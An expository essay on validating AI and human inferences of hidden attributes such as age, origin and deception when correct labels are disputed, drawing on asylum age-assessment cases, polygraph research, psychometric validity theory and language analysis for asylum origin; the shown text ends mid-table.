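# Validating AI Inferences of Hidden Attributes When Ground Truth Is Contested

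## What a hidden-attribute classifier is and how validation normally works

A hidden-attribute classifier is a program that sorts people or other AI systems by a property that nobody can observe directly. Examples include the age of a person without documents, where a speaker grew up, whether someone intends harm, and whether a statement is a lie. The program takes something observable, such as a photograph, a recording, or text written by a language model, and returns a score or a category. Validating the program means finding out how far to trust its outputs, and developers ordinarily do this by comparing them with correct answers from another source. For hidden attributes, that source may not exist, may be disputed, or may be no more reliable than the program.

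In March 2024 a young Eritrean, identified in the court record as BSB, climbed out of a lorry at Folkestone in southern England and claimed asylum. He had no papers and gave his date of birth as 14 April 2007, which made him 16 and legally a child. Two border officers looked at him and estimated that he was 28. Social workers from a London borough then estimated 22 to 25, in an enquiry that the borough later withdrew. The National Age Assessment Board, an agency of the Home Office (the British interior ministry), interviewed him over five meetings, estimated that he was 19 to 22 and settled on 19. The Board chose as his birthday a date that he had given, along with a false name, to officials at Dunkirk a month before he reached England.

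Officials had photographed BSB twice at Dunkirk, three days apart. The Board's assessors saw that his beard had grown noticeably between the two pictures. The judge for the Upper Tribunal (2026) saw no difference except the colour of BSB's top. The judge declared that the date of birth BSB gave was correct, largely because his account of his schooling and journey had stayed consistent through many retellings and three and a half hours of cross-examination.

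Nobody used AI in that case, but suppose an official had run one of the photographs through a program that estimates age from faces, and the program had returned 19. No document could show whether 19 was right. The nearest substitute is the tribunal's declaration, which the judge reached on the balance of probabilities, giving the young person the benefit of the doubt as the law requires in marginal cases. A large collection of such declarations would contain some wrong ages, and the benefit-of-the-doubt rule would skew the errors towards counting adults as children. In its public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), the Home Office says it is testing this technology throughout 2026 and aims to give it to border officers in 2027 as one more piece of information for their decisions. It also admits that no technique, human or automatic, can determine a person's age precisely without official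 documents.

### Testing on cases held back from training

The UK Parliament's science and technology office, POST, divides facial age estimation into three steps. A camera captures a face, software converts the image into numbers, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates age from the numbers. Each training photograph comes with a recorded answer, here the person's age, called the *label*. The procedure that produced the label, such as checking a birth certificate, is the *reference standard*. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

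A flexible enough program can memorise its training labels, so success on the training cases proves little. Developers therefore divide the labelled cases before they begin. They fit the program to a training set, use a validation set for choices such as the design of the model and the cut-off score, and save a test set for evaluating the finished procedure. Despite its name, the validation set plays no part in that final evaluation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, classifies any cases that help a developer decide when to stop training as development data, whatever the developer calls them. When many teams compete on the same test set, it becomes a benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick"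 on which machine learning depends.

A test set can mislead simply because it is small. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 18 test cases, of which about three should have the attribute. A random draw may include only one. A program that gets 17 of the 18 right would then have 94.4% accuracy, but there would be almost no evidence that it can find the attribute. A different draw might give 14 out of 18, or 77.8%.

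When no existing data source gives the correct label, people have to supply it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) covers classifiers that search AI systems' activity logs. Some features in those logs have a clear answer, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For subjective features, the paper recommends recruiting several raters and ideally keeping them from seeing the classifier's outputs or knowing what result the researcher expects.

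Several raters cure some errors and leave others untouched, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a fallible measurement and write it as a sum:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the case, β is error caused by the difficulty of the case itself, ρ is the annotator's consistent tendency to err in one direction, and σ is momentary error from causes such as tiredness or distraction. Averaging over many annotators reduces σ, and it reduces ρ to the extent that their tendencies differ. It doesn't reduce β, because everyone who labels the case faces the same difficulty. If a hard journey has made a 16-year-old boy look 23, ten assessors may well agree that he is 23.

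Something similar happened to ASB, a Sudanese asylum seeker whose age the Upper Tribunal (2026) decided in another judgment. Three immigration officials agreed that he was 23. Five days later, two social workers in Liverpool, who knew the Home Office's figure when they wrote their report, put him at 23 to 25. The judge found that he had been 16. The social workers had compared his behaviour with that of teenagers they had worked with before, but the judge observed that nothing showed those earlier age judgements to be sound, so the comparison relied on unverified labels. The tribunal's finding could also be mistaken, but the two matching assessments were weaker evidence than they looked.

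### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Once each test case has a label, a developer can count how many cases with the attribute the program flags or misses, and how many cases without it the program flags or passes. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the attribute that the program flags. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the attribute that the program passes. The *base rate* is the share of the tested group that has the attribute.

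A decision-maker usually wants to know how likely it is that a flagged person has the attribute. This probability is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on the base rate. For example, suppose a program with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.85 is applied to 1,000 people, 10% of whom have the attribute.

| | Has the attribute | Lacks the attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
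| Flagged | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flagged people, 85 have the attribute, or about 39%. Most of the flags are wrong, although the program errs on only 15% of either group, because the group without the attribute is nine times as large. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

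If the base rate were 50%, 85% of the same program's flags would be correct. At 1%, about 5% would be. For 90% of flags to be correct at the original base rate of 10%, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99% without changing sensitivity.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the US National Research Council, gives a starker hypothetical example in which a lie detector catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 16% of truthful people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 4,800, of whom 4,000 are guilty. Among 10,000 laboratory employees, ten of them spies, it flags 1,606, of whom eight are spies.

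The percentage of correct answers is a poor summary because of the same arithmetic. In the table above, the program is right 85% of the time, but a program that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time. The National Research Council gives an example with a stricter cut-off, at which the hypothetical lie detector is right about 99.5% of the employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Where to put the cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

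Sensitivity and specificity can also change when the program moves to a new setting. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that both vary with how patients present, which tests the patients have already had, and how the reference standard is defined. A study with only healthy people in its comparison group may not reflect how the test performs in a clinic. An age classifier would score very well on a mixture of ten-year-olds and forty-year-olds, but that result would be of little use to an officer facing someone who might be 17 or 19.

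### Four ways the correct answer can be contested

All four counts depend on a label that somebody is entitled to call correct. People can dispute the label for a hidden attribute on at least four grounds, and several may apply in the same case.

**The fact exists but nobody recorded it.** BSB's mother told him his date of birth and they celebrated it every year, but she has died and he does not recall having any official document before he reached England. The dispute is about evidence, and a reliable birth record would end it. Developers can get good labels for this attribute, but only from people who have documents.

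**The category does not match the question.** An analyst may be able to work out from a speech sample where somebody learned to talk. But an asylum authority that commissions such a study, known as language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO), may want to know the person's nationality, which is a legal status. BSB, for example, is an Eritrean national who left Eritrea at about the age of three, grew up in a suburb of Addis Ababa, and spoke to British officials through an interpreter of Amharic, an Ethiopian language. An analyst could correctly trace his speech to Ethiopia without establishing his citizenship.

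The National Research Council found a similar confusion about what the test was meant to detect in the polygraph screening of staff at American nuclear weapons laboratories. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 gave significant responses and were then "cleared" after admitting to minor security lapses. Agency officials said the target was serious breaches. By that definition, all 85 were false alarms, unless some of them were hiding something worse. Examiners seemed to count the admissions as successes, which implies that the target was any lapse. But then people who passed should count as misses if they had also committed minor lapses, and the reviewers had often heard that almost everyone with a clearance had done so. A more accurate polygraph would not settle which definition to use.

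A label for deception has to record a mental state, because to lie is to assert something one believes to be false. Knowing what happened is not enough to identify a lie, since people also make false statements in good faith. In BSB's case, the judge concluded that BSB had lied about falling asleep in a lorry in Brussels and waking up in England. The judge inferred this from BSB's admission that he had repeatedly tried to cross. The same judge noted that the assessors who interviewed BSB at length had found him "sincere", and broadly shared their impression.

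Polygraph examiners rely on a longer inference, in which lying causes psychological arousal and the arousal changes sweating, breathing and heart rate. A truthful person who fears a false accusation may show the same changes. Confessions can serve as labels, but they come from interrogation, and a suspect may confess because he believes the polygraph works. With a language model, researchers must also decide what would count as a belief.

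**The fact concerns what would have happened.** An officer who turns someone away because of a suspected plan never learns whether that person would have carried it out. The National Research Council describes this problem for job applicants. The obvious way to validate a pre-employment polygraph test is to compare the later conduct of people who scored as deceptive with that of people who scored as truthful, but this is impractical if the employer rejects everyone in the deceptive group. The council suggested comparing employees across the range of scores that led to a job, and knew of no study that had done so. Even that comparison would leave out the applicants with the most suspicious scores. Unlike deception about the past, intent can also change, so an attack that never came does not prove that nobody planned one.

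### Why a higher benchmark score does not settle these disputes

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the benchmark is now considered essentially "solved". That description is reasonable because readers rarely disagree about which digit is on the page, so matching the labels is almost the same as succeeding at the task.

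When labels are contested, a classifier's score against them can differ greatly from its actual accuracy. If a panel's decisions serve as the labels for 1,000 age disputes and 100 of those decisions are wrong, a perfect age estimator would match 900 labels and score 90%. A program that had learned to reproduce the panel's decisions, including its errors, would score 100%. A developer who replaced the first program with the second would report a large improvement even though the estimates had become worse.

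Birth certificates would remove that fault, but the benchmark would then measure performance only on people who have them. Its results would be relevant to BSB only if a face like his, after forced labour in Libya and months on the street, shows age in the same way as the faces in the test. Even perfect recognition of dialects would not show how many speakers of a dialect hold a given nationality. A closer match with confessions shows only that a program is better at predicting confessions. A benchmark for intent built from later conduct covers only people who were allowed to go ahead, so a higher score on it is no evidence of accuracy for people whom officials stopped.

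In each case the missing premise needs support from outside the test set. It is one link in what testing specialists call a validity argument, the chain of inferences from an observation to a decision. The National Research Council takes the same position on the polygraph. It argues that a test must be accurate to be valid, but that accuracy in trials is not enough, and users also need a tested theory of how and why the test works. It compares the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Engineers understand how different materials register on the X-ray image, so they have grounds to expect the machine to reveal objects concealed in ways that no trial has included.

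## What a score is claimed to mean: validity theory

Psychologists had to deal with missing correct answers long before anyone trained a classifier. In the early decades of mental testing, they mostly judged a test by how well it predicted something else, called the *criterion*, such as later job performance, and considered the test valid for whatever it predicted. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes two weaknesses of this view. Many attributes, such as anxiety, have no agreed criterion. Where there is one, showing that it is sound takes a further criterion, and so on without end. Hathcoat illustrates this with the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example of a person who sorts good apples from bad by their colour and can check the method only by already knowing which apples are good.

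### Validating a test without a criterion

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research a test needs before publication. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity. A *construct* is an attribute that a psychologist postulates and expects to show in people's test performance. Because there is no correct answer to compare the score with, the psychologist works out what else should be true if the score has the proposed meaning, then checks whether it is.

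Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) A psychologist can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But if the psychologist proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. Further findings then become relevant. X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score of four diagnostic groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. The case for anxiety depends on all these findings together, because none of the measures gives a correct answer against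 which to check X.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the set of laws that connect a construct with observable things and with other constructs. Their method can be used to check age estimates without birth certificates. If a program tracks age, two photographs of the same person taken five years apart should get estimates about five years apart on average, and older siblings should get higher estimates than younger ones. However, a program that added three years to everyone's age would pass both checks, so passing them does not show that a person estimated to be 19 is actually 19.

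A test can become more trustworthy than the labels that first justified it. People originally judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer looked promising because it roughly agreed with their judgments. It then proved more consistent than touch, as samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists also developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. Similarly, an age estimator that matches only 90% of a panel's decisions could become more trustworthy than the panel, if relations with other variables showed that the panel was wrong where the two disagreed.

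Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that when an expected correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie with the test, the other measure or the theory. They also noted that people need to accept roughly the same network before they can agree on the evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study may convince one and not the other. The polygraph examiners who counted minor lapses as successes had the same disagreement with officials who were looking for serious breaches.

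They also wanted researchers to estimate a degree of validity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%. Few researchers make such estimates, and as a result the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*. Hathcoat reports a near-consensus that nobody has found networks of laws like this in education or the social sciences. In practice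 researchers have looser sets of correlations, which can fit several constructs at once.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Correlations are more informative when a researcher chooses them to separate rival explanations. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to do this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute. *Discriminant* evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of attributes that ought to differ. Researchers need both because every score reflects the method as well as the attribute. A questionnaire score, for instance, depends partly on how readily a person agrees with a statement regardless of its content.

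Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a grid. The invented figures below are for deception and fear, each scored once from body sensors and once by people reading a transcript.

| | Deception (sensors) | Fear (sensors) | Deception (transcript) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (sensors) | 0.75 | | |
| Deception (transcript) | 0.40 | 0.36 | |
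| Fear (transcript) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The two deception scores correlate at 0.40, which would look like modest support if a developer published only that number. However, the sensor deception score correlates almost as well (0.38) with the transcript fear score, although those two scores share neither attribute nor method. It correlates far better (0.75) with the fear score from the same sensors. Campbell and Fiske's criteria call for 0.40 to be clearly the largest of the three. They also call for the same pattern of relations between attributes under every method, which can be checked only with at least three attributes. The grid removes the grounds for treating the sensor score as specific to lying, though it cannot rule out that liars really are more frightened than other people.

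Grids built from real data were often worse. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31 and with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, which gave no reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability.

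For Campbell and Fiske, agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and agreement between very different methods shows validity, with many degrees in between. The three officials who agreed on the age of the asylum seeker ASB had used much the same method, so their agreement was mainly evidence of reliability.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) brought all these kinds of evidence under one concept. It defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. On this view, a test is not valid in itself, and the same score may support one interpretation but not another.

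Messick named two main threats to validity. A test *underrepresents* its construct if it leaves out something important, as a test of deception would if it covered false statements but not misleading omissions. Its scores contain *construct-irrelevant variance* if something other than the construct affects them, as when hardship makes a face look older and so raises an estimate of the person's age. His checklist for validation covers the content of the test, the processes people use to respond to it, how their responses are combined into a score, how far results carry over to other groups and settings, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the test.

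Specialists disagree about the last item. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) treated the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of using it as an ethical one. By 1995 Messick was including both in validity, though he did not count every harm against a test. Suppose an age-estimation program sends some 16-year-olds to adult accommodation because it mistakes the effects of hardship for age. That harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance, so it counts against validity. If the program correctly identifies adults and they then lose access to children's services, any objection is to the policy.

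Messick acknowledged the complaint that including social consequences overburdens the concept of validity. He answered that testing already involves values, since names such as "competence" and "intelligence" carry judgements of worth, and that his framework only makes those values explicit. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, takes the complaint further and argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it.

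Under both positions, someone still has to justify using the scores. Separating what a score means from whether its use is justified, as Cizek recommends, makes it harder for an agency to present a good accuracy study as approval to deploy. But Messick has a point that the consequences of use can be evidence of what a score means. If successful appeals against an age program came mostly from people of one nationality, that might be the first sign that its scores reflected something besides age.

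### The four links from an observation to a decision

A developer who tried to collect every kind of evidence on Messick's list might never finish. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, wanted to make validation manageable, and *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* notes that he rejected the idea that every validation needs every kind of evidence. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains his two-step procedure. The developer first states the intended interpretation and use, including each inference on the way from score to decision, and then evaluates the evidence for those inferences. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four such inferences, usually called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. All four are involved in concluding "the program estimates that he is over 18, so treat him as an adult".

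*Scoring* is the step from a face in front of a camera to a recorded number. To support this step, an agency needs rules for lighting and image quality, a record of which software version ran, and checks that operators follow the procedure. The step fails if the software measured a bystander's face, or if the officer took several photographs and kept the one with the highest estimate.

*Generalisation* is the step from that number to what the program would typically return for the same person, with other photographs, cameras and operators. The evidence for it comes from photographing the same people repeatedly under the conditions of actual use. If the program returned 19 for one of BSB's two Dunkirk photographs and 16 for the other, this step would be in doubt, because the photographs were taken three days apart. Even modest variation matters near a threshold. Suppose a boy's estimates follow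 a bell curve with a mean of 17.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About 37% of his photographs would produce an estimate of 18 or over. If the errors were independent, the average of nine estimates would be 18 or over about 16% of the time.

*Extrapolation* is the step from the program's typical estimate to the person's real age, and contested labels weaken this step most. To support it, a developer needs results for people whose ages are reliably known and who resemble the person in question in origin, health and history. A tested account of how faces change with age would also help, as would agreement with another kind of age evidence. Among people of the same age, estimates should not rise with hardship. The extrapolation would fail for BSB if 16-year-olds with documented ages who had made similar journeys received an average estimate of 20. Extra photographs would not help,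 since the estimates from them would all have the same bias.

*Decision* is the step from a conclusion about age to the treatment of a person. The agency needs a legal rule that makes 18 the threshold, the rates of both kinds of error, an account of what happens to a child placed among adults and to an adult placed among children, and a comparison with alternatives such as a longer interview. This step can fail even when the other three hold. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that someone is an adult, and the law gives him the benefit of the doubt, "treat him as an adult" may not follow. The same evidence could still justify a full assessment. The Home Office plans to give officers the estimate as one more piece of information. This use also involves a weaker claim, but it needs evidence about how much weight officers give the number.

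Doubts accumulate along the chain, so an official who was 90% sure of each link, given the ones before it, could be only about 66% sure that all four held. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) examines a checklist for assessing how people set up a surgical robot, and shows how the decision link can limit the uses of a sound test. Its main evidence for generalisation came from independent raters who could not see each other's scores. The paper concludes that the checklist is fit for feedback during training but not yet for accreditation.

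*The interpretation-use argument* reports that critics have called Kane's approach impractical because it is so flexible. Messick worried that a developer might leave an assumption out of the argument, in which case nobody would look for evidence about it. He found an example in Kane's own analysis of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane listed seven assumptions, but none dealt with how the answers combined into a total. With a total score, a student could make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, even if calculus required both.

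### Whether the attribute has to exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this whole tradition's account of validity. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity is then a property that a test either has or lacks, regardless of what anyone can prove. Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network, which on Hathcoat's reading does not require anything in the world to correspond to the construct.

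The realists have a strong point that scores can correlate with an attribute for the wrong reason. Suppose all the children in a set of photographs posed for a school photographer and all the adults used passport booths. A program could separate the children from the adults by the background alone. Its results would correlate well with age without depending on anyone's face, and the program would be useless at a border.

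Age easily meets the realist condition, since it exists and growing older changes a face. Deception is a harder case. The National Research Council's review of the polygraph found no scientific evidence that lying has a consistent psychological significance for everybody, and noted that the bodily signs of arousal vary considerably between individuals. The causal path from a lie to the polygraph chart may therefore exist in some people and not in others. An attribute such as "dangerousness" may not correspond to any single thing inside a person that could cause a score.

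But the realist condition is too weak to justify a decision. A program whose estimates rose with age but were always ten years too high would satisfy it. Researchers also need evidence and argument to establish whether the attribute causes the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* therefore treats the two accounts as complementary, since the realists describe what a correct measurement would be and Kane describes how to justify the belief that one has it. In Kane's chain, the causal claim belongs to extrapolation. The National Research Council allows that a test based on weak theory could have practical value in settings where its accuracy is well established, but this exception is little help when nobody can establish the accuracy.

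### Validity theory in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). In Chew and colleagues' summary, they argued that many failures of fairness and validity come from a mismatch between a construct, such as risk, merit or toxicity, and the recorded quantity that stands in for it. In 2025 Wallach and others extended the argument to generative AI, arguing that evaluating it is a problem of social-science measurement, in which researchers have to define what a benchmark is supposed to measure and then validate it.

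More recent work applies Kane's chain of inferences to whole AI systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the score is a model's result on a set of evaluation data, and the last inference is that this performance justifies using a given decision rule for a given purpose. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme that rates the maturity of AI agents, uses the same four inferences but offers evidence only for parts of the first two. Its extrapolation inference is that a low rating reflects weak mechanisms in the agent rather than missing documentation. The paper also makes predictions for a later study, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. One is that agents with higher scores will fail less often when experimenters introduce tool and network faults.

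In practice, researchers often don't define the concept they are measuring. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals for studies that used a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to decide whether a post is offensive. It found 50 such tasks in 27 papers. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.

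In 39 of the 50 tasks (38 according to one of the review's charts), researchers compared the model's output with "gold-standard" labels, and in eight they reported no validation. The labels themselves often needed checking. For eight tasks, researchers produced the reference labels with an off-the-shelf program, such as a tool that counts emotional words, and for six of those they did not test whether the program worked on their material. For six tasks with human labels, they did not report how much the labellers agreed. One comparison used 50 of 68,000 posts. These counts come from a small group of papers. Two people each coded about half of the papers, and the main coder then reviewed the other's work.

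Comparison with existing labels is convergent evidence, and most of these researchers collected no other kind. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one type. Desai and colleagues warn that such comparisons can carry old mistakes of definition and measurement into new systems, as would happen if a program learned a panel's errors about age. Discriminant checks were rare, but the review describes one in which researchers searched a large collection of web text used for training language models to see whether it contained their validation data, since a model trained on that data might have scored well by memorizing the answers.

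## Origin: testing whether speech reveals where someone comes from

Since 1993, governments have used language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) when an asylum applicant's documents are missing or in doubt. It relies on the traces in people's speech of where they grew up. These traces can be very precise. Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, describe a tape about a series of murders that reached West Yorkshire Police in the 1970s. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed the speaker in the northern suburbs of Sunderland, a city in north-east England. In 2005 police arrested the speaker, a hoaxer, and found that he lived within two miles of the area Ellis had identified.

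The arrest provided a correct answer to compare with Ellis's. Asylum authorities rarely get one, because usually nobody establishes where an applicant grew up, whether the applicant stays, leaves or appeals.

### From the interview to the report

In Britain, an official who doubts an asylum applicant's account can order a language analysis from a contractor. The main suppliers have been two Swedish firms, Sprakab and Verified. In *Duly verified?* (2018), the linguist Yaron Matras examined 50 of Verified's reports on people who said they were Syrian. Half spoke Arabic and half spoke Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish. Matras also writes reports for applicants' lawyers, and the cases came from such lawyers.

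An interviewer, usually from Syria, calls the applicant by telephone or Skype and asks him to talk in his home language about his town, family, work, food and festivals. The call typically lasts a little over 20 minutes. Native speakers whom the firm calls analysts then pick out features of his speech. A second employee, the "linguist", writes a report that lists a handful of features of pronunciation and grammar, sometimes with a little vocabulary, and compares them with published descriptions of dialects. The report's conclusion is given on a seven-point scale, from high certainty that the speech is consistent with the claimed background to high certainty that it is not. Verified promises a preliminary conclusion within thirty minutes of the interview.

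Usually the authority wants to know whether a stated origin is true, a task specialists call verification. If it has already rejected the claim and wants to know where to send the person, the task is classification. This is generally harder because the person could be from anywhere.

### Germany's automated system

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software for a similar purpose since 2017. The program is called DIAS, from the German for "dialect identification assistant". The Sussex Centre for Migration Research attributes its introduction to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

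*Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, describes the procedure. If an applicant over 14 has no identity documents, or suspicious ones, a staff member dials an internal number and hands the applicant the phone. The applicant describes a picture in his mother tongue for two or three minutes. DIAS extracts statistics about his pronunciation, the frequency of different speech sounds, and his syntax. It compares these with its language models, statistical summaries of recordings in each dialect it covers. BAMF bought most of the recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

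The result is a set of percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects (Gulf, Levantine, Maghrebi, Egyptian and Iraqi) as well as Dari and Farsi. BAMF tells staff in its *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren* that the match can help verify or falsify the applicant's country of origin. If the result contradicts the applicant's account, the interviewer can question them more closely at the hearing. BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) introduced staff to a 2022 update that removed the need to import the result into the case file by hand. BAMF stresses that people make the decision on all the evidence, but it cannot say precisely how they weigh the result.

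### From speech to upbringing, and from upbringing to nationality

As BSB's case showed, knowing where someone learned to talk, or was *socialised*, does not establish their nationality. Yet BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, another staff instruction, permits the method only for determining the state or region of origin. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so a result of "95% Levantine" gives an official almost no reason to choose Syria over Jordan.

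In Kane's chain of inferences, the gap comes after scoring and generalisation, at the step from dialect to nationality. The software may record the features correctly and return the same percentages for a second recording, but that step may still fail. It is weakest for people from border areas, speakers of minority dialects and people who have migrated for years.

People of different nationalities can speak the same dialect on either side of a border. In *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, Matras (2025) describes a young Kurmanji speaker who said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from Iraq. His family had moved to a refugee camp in Iraq when he was eight, and he later worked there. The firm Sprakab concluded that he spoke like someone from northern Iraq. The consultant who advised the firm on what forms to expect in his village came from Armenia and had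 never visited Syria. A counter-analysis found some forms more typical of Syria and others more typical of Iraq, and the tribunal accepted that this mixture fitted his life history. But a similar mixture might also fit an Iraqi Kurd with Syrian neighbours.

An analyst may not know what to expect from a minority dialect. Verified had no published descriptions of Kurmanji from Syria, so it relied on its consultants and on descriptions of dialects attributed to Iraq. In one case it treated the pronunciation *dixazin* for "you want", instead of *dixwazin*, as evidence against a Syrian origin. Matras traced this rule to a study based on the speech of one of its authors, who came from Turkey. Recordings in a database Matras helped build contain both *x* and *xw* on both sides of the border. In Verified's transcript of the interview, its Syrian analyst used both in one sentence.

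Long migration makes origin even harder to judge, because it can make a truthful applicant sound like an impostor. One 17-year-old said he had left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and then shared a flat with an Egyptian. He said "you bring" with an Egyptian *g*, but immediately corrected it to the Syrian sound. He also used the Syrian word for "not" in places where no Syrian would. These could be the mistakes of an Egyptian imitating a Syrian, or of a nervous Syrian trying to suppress habits he picked up in Egypt. Matras found distinctively Egyptian forms in 11 of the 25 Arabic recordings and acknowledges that an analyst cannot always tell which explanation is right.

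Foulkes and French analysed the speech of a man with this kind of mixed history, who had been living as "Lord Buckingham" under a dead child's name. He spoke mostly standard southern English but sometimes pronounced the *r* in words such as "car". They consulted colleagues in several countries. A Canadian linguist leaned towards a British dialect, but overall the group thought he was probably American. He turned out to be Charles Stopford from Florida. Foulkes and colleagues report that even this large team found it extremely hard to agree, although no varieties of any language are better documented than British and American English.

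### Native speakers and linguists

Linguists have argued for two decades about who should judge such recordings. In 2004 a group of them published guidelines for governments, recommending that only qualified linguists with up-to-date expertise in the language make judgements about language and regional identity. They also recommended that analysts name a linguistic community instead of a country, give examples that others can check, and express their certainty in words instead of percentages. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics took a broader position, accepting contributions from both linguists with in-depth research knowledge of the language and trained native speakers working under a linguist's supervision.

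British courts also considered the analysts' qualifications. The UK Supreme Court ruled on Sprakab's reports in May 2014, after several earlier decisions in England and Scotland. According to Matras's summary of these rulings, the courts accepted that Sprakab was qualified in principle to assess people's backgrounds, but they had concerns about its consultants' undisclosed qualifications and criticised the firm for acting as an advocate for the Home Office. The Home Office then made Verified its main supplier. Matras found that none of the 14 people who wrote the 50 Verified reports in his collection knew Arabic or Kurdish.

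Qualifications are only an indirect sign of accuracy. A better test is to play listeners recordings of speakers whose origin is known. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, reports a 2009 experiment of this kind from the University of York. Forty-two listeners heard seven people speak English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, and judged whether each was speaking Ghanaian English. Ghanaians without linguistic training got 86% right. When "unsure" answers were left out, academic phoneticians scored 81%, undergraduate linguists 68% and practising LADO professionals 55%.

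A listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have been right about 71% of the time, which makes the professionals' score look alarming. But they had only short recordings and a three-page guide, none had expertise in these accents, and some could not consult a native speaker as they normally would. The test also had only two Nigerian voices, too few to estimate how often each group would accept a false claim.

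Wilson's results suggest that native speakers and phoneticians notice different things. One speaker misled 44% of the Ghanaian native speakers but only 10% of the academic phoneticians, while another misled 11% and 40% respectively. Lingua, the Swiss agency, already combines the two kinds of knowledge to some extent. Its linguists do the analysis, but the native speakers who conduct the interviews can pass on their impressions for the linguists to investigate.

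In a later York experiment, all the listeners were native speakers. For *A Comparative Analysis of Nigerian Linguistically-Naïve Native Speakers*, Muhammad-Gombe, French and Chodroff recruited 80 Nigerians without linguistic training and 25 Nigerian linguists. The listeners' first languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri and Yoruba. They heard 18 recordings of English, each about 30 seconds long, and chose the speaker's first language from those four or answered "non-Nigerian". Sixteen of the speakers were Nigerian, one was from Ghana and one from Guinea.

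| Correct answers for | Non-linguists | Linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the listener's own language | 76.6% | 76.0% |
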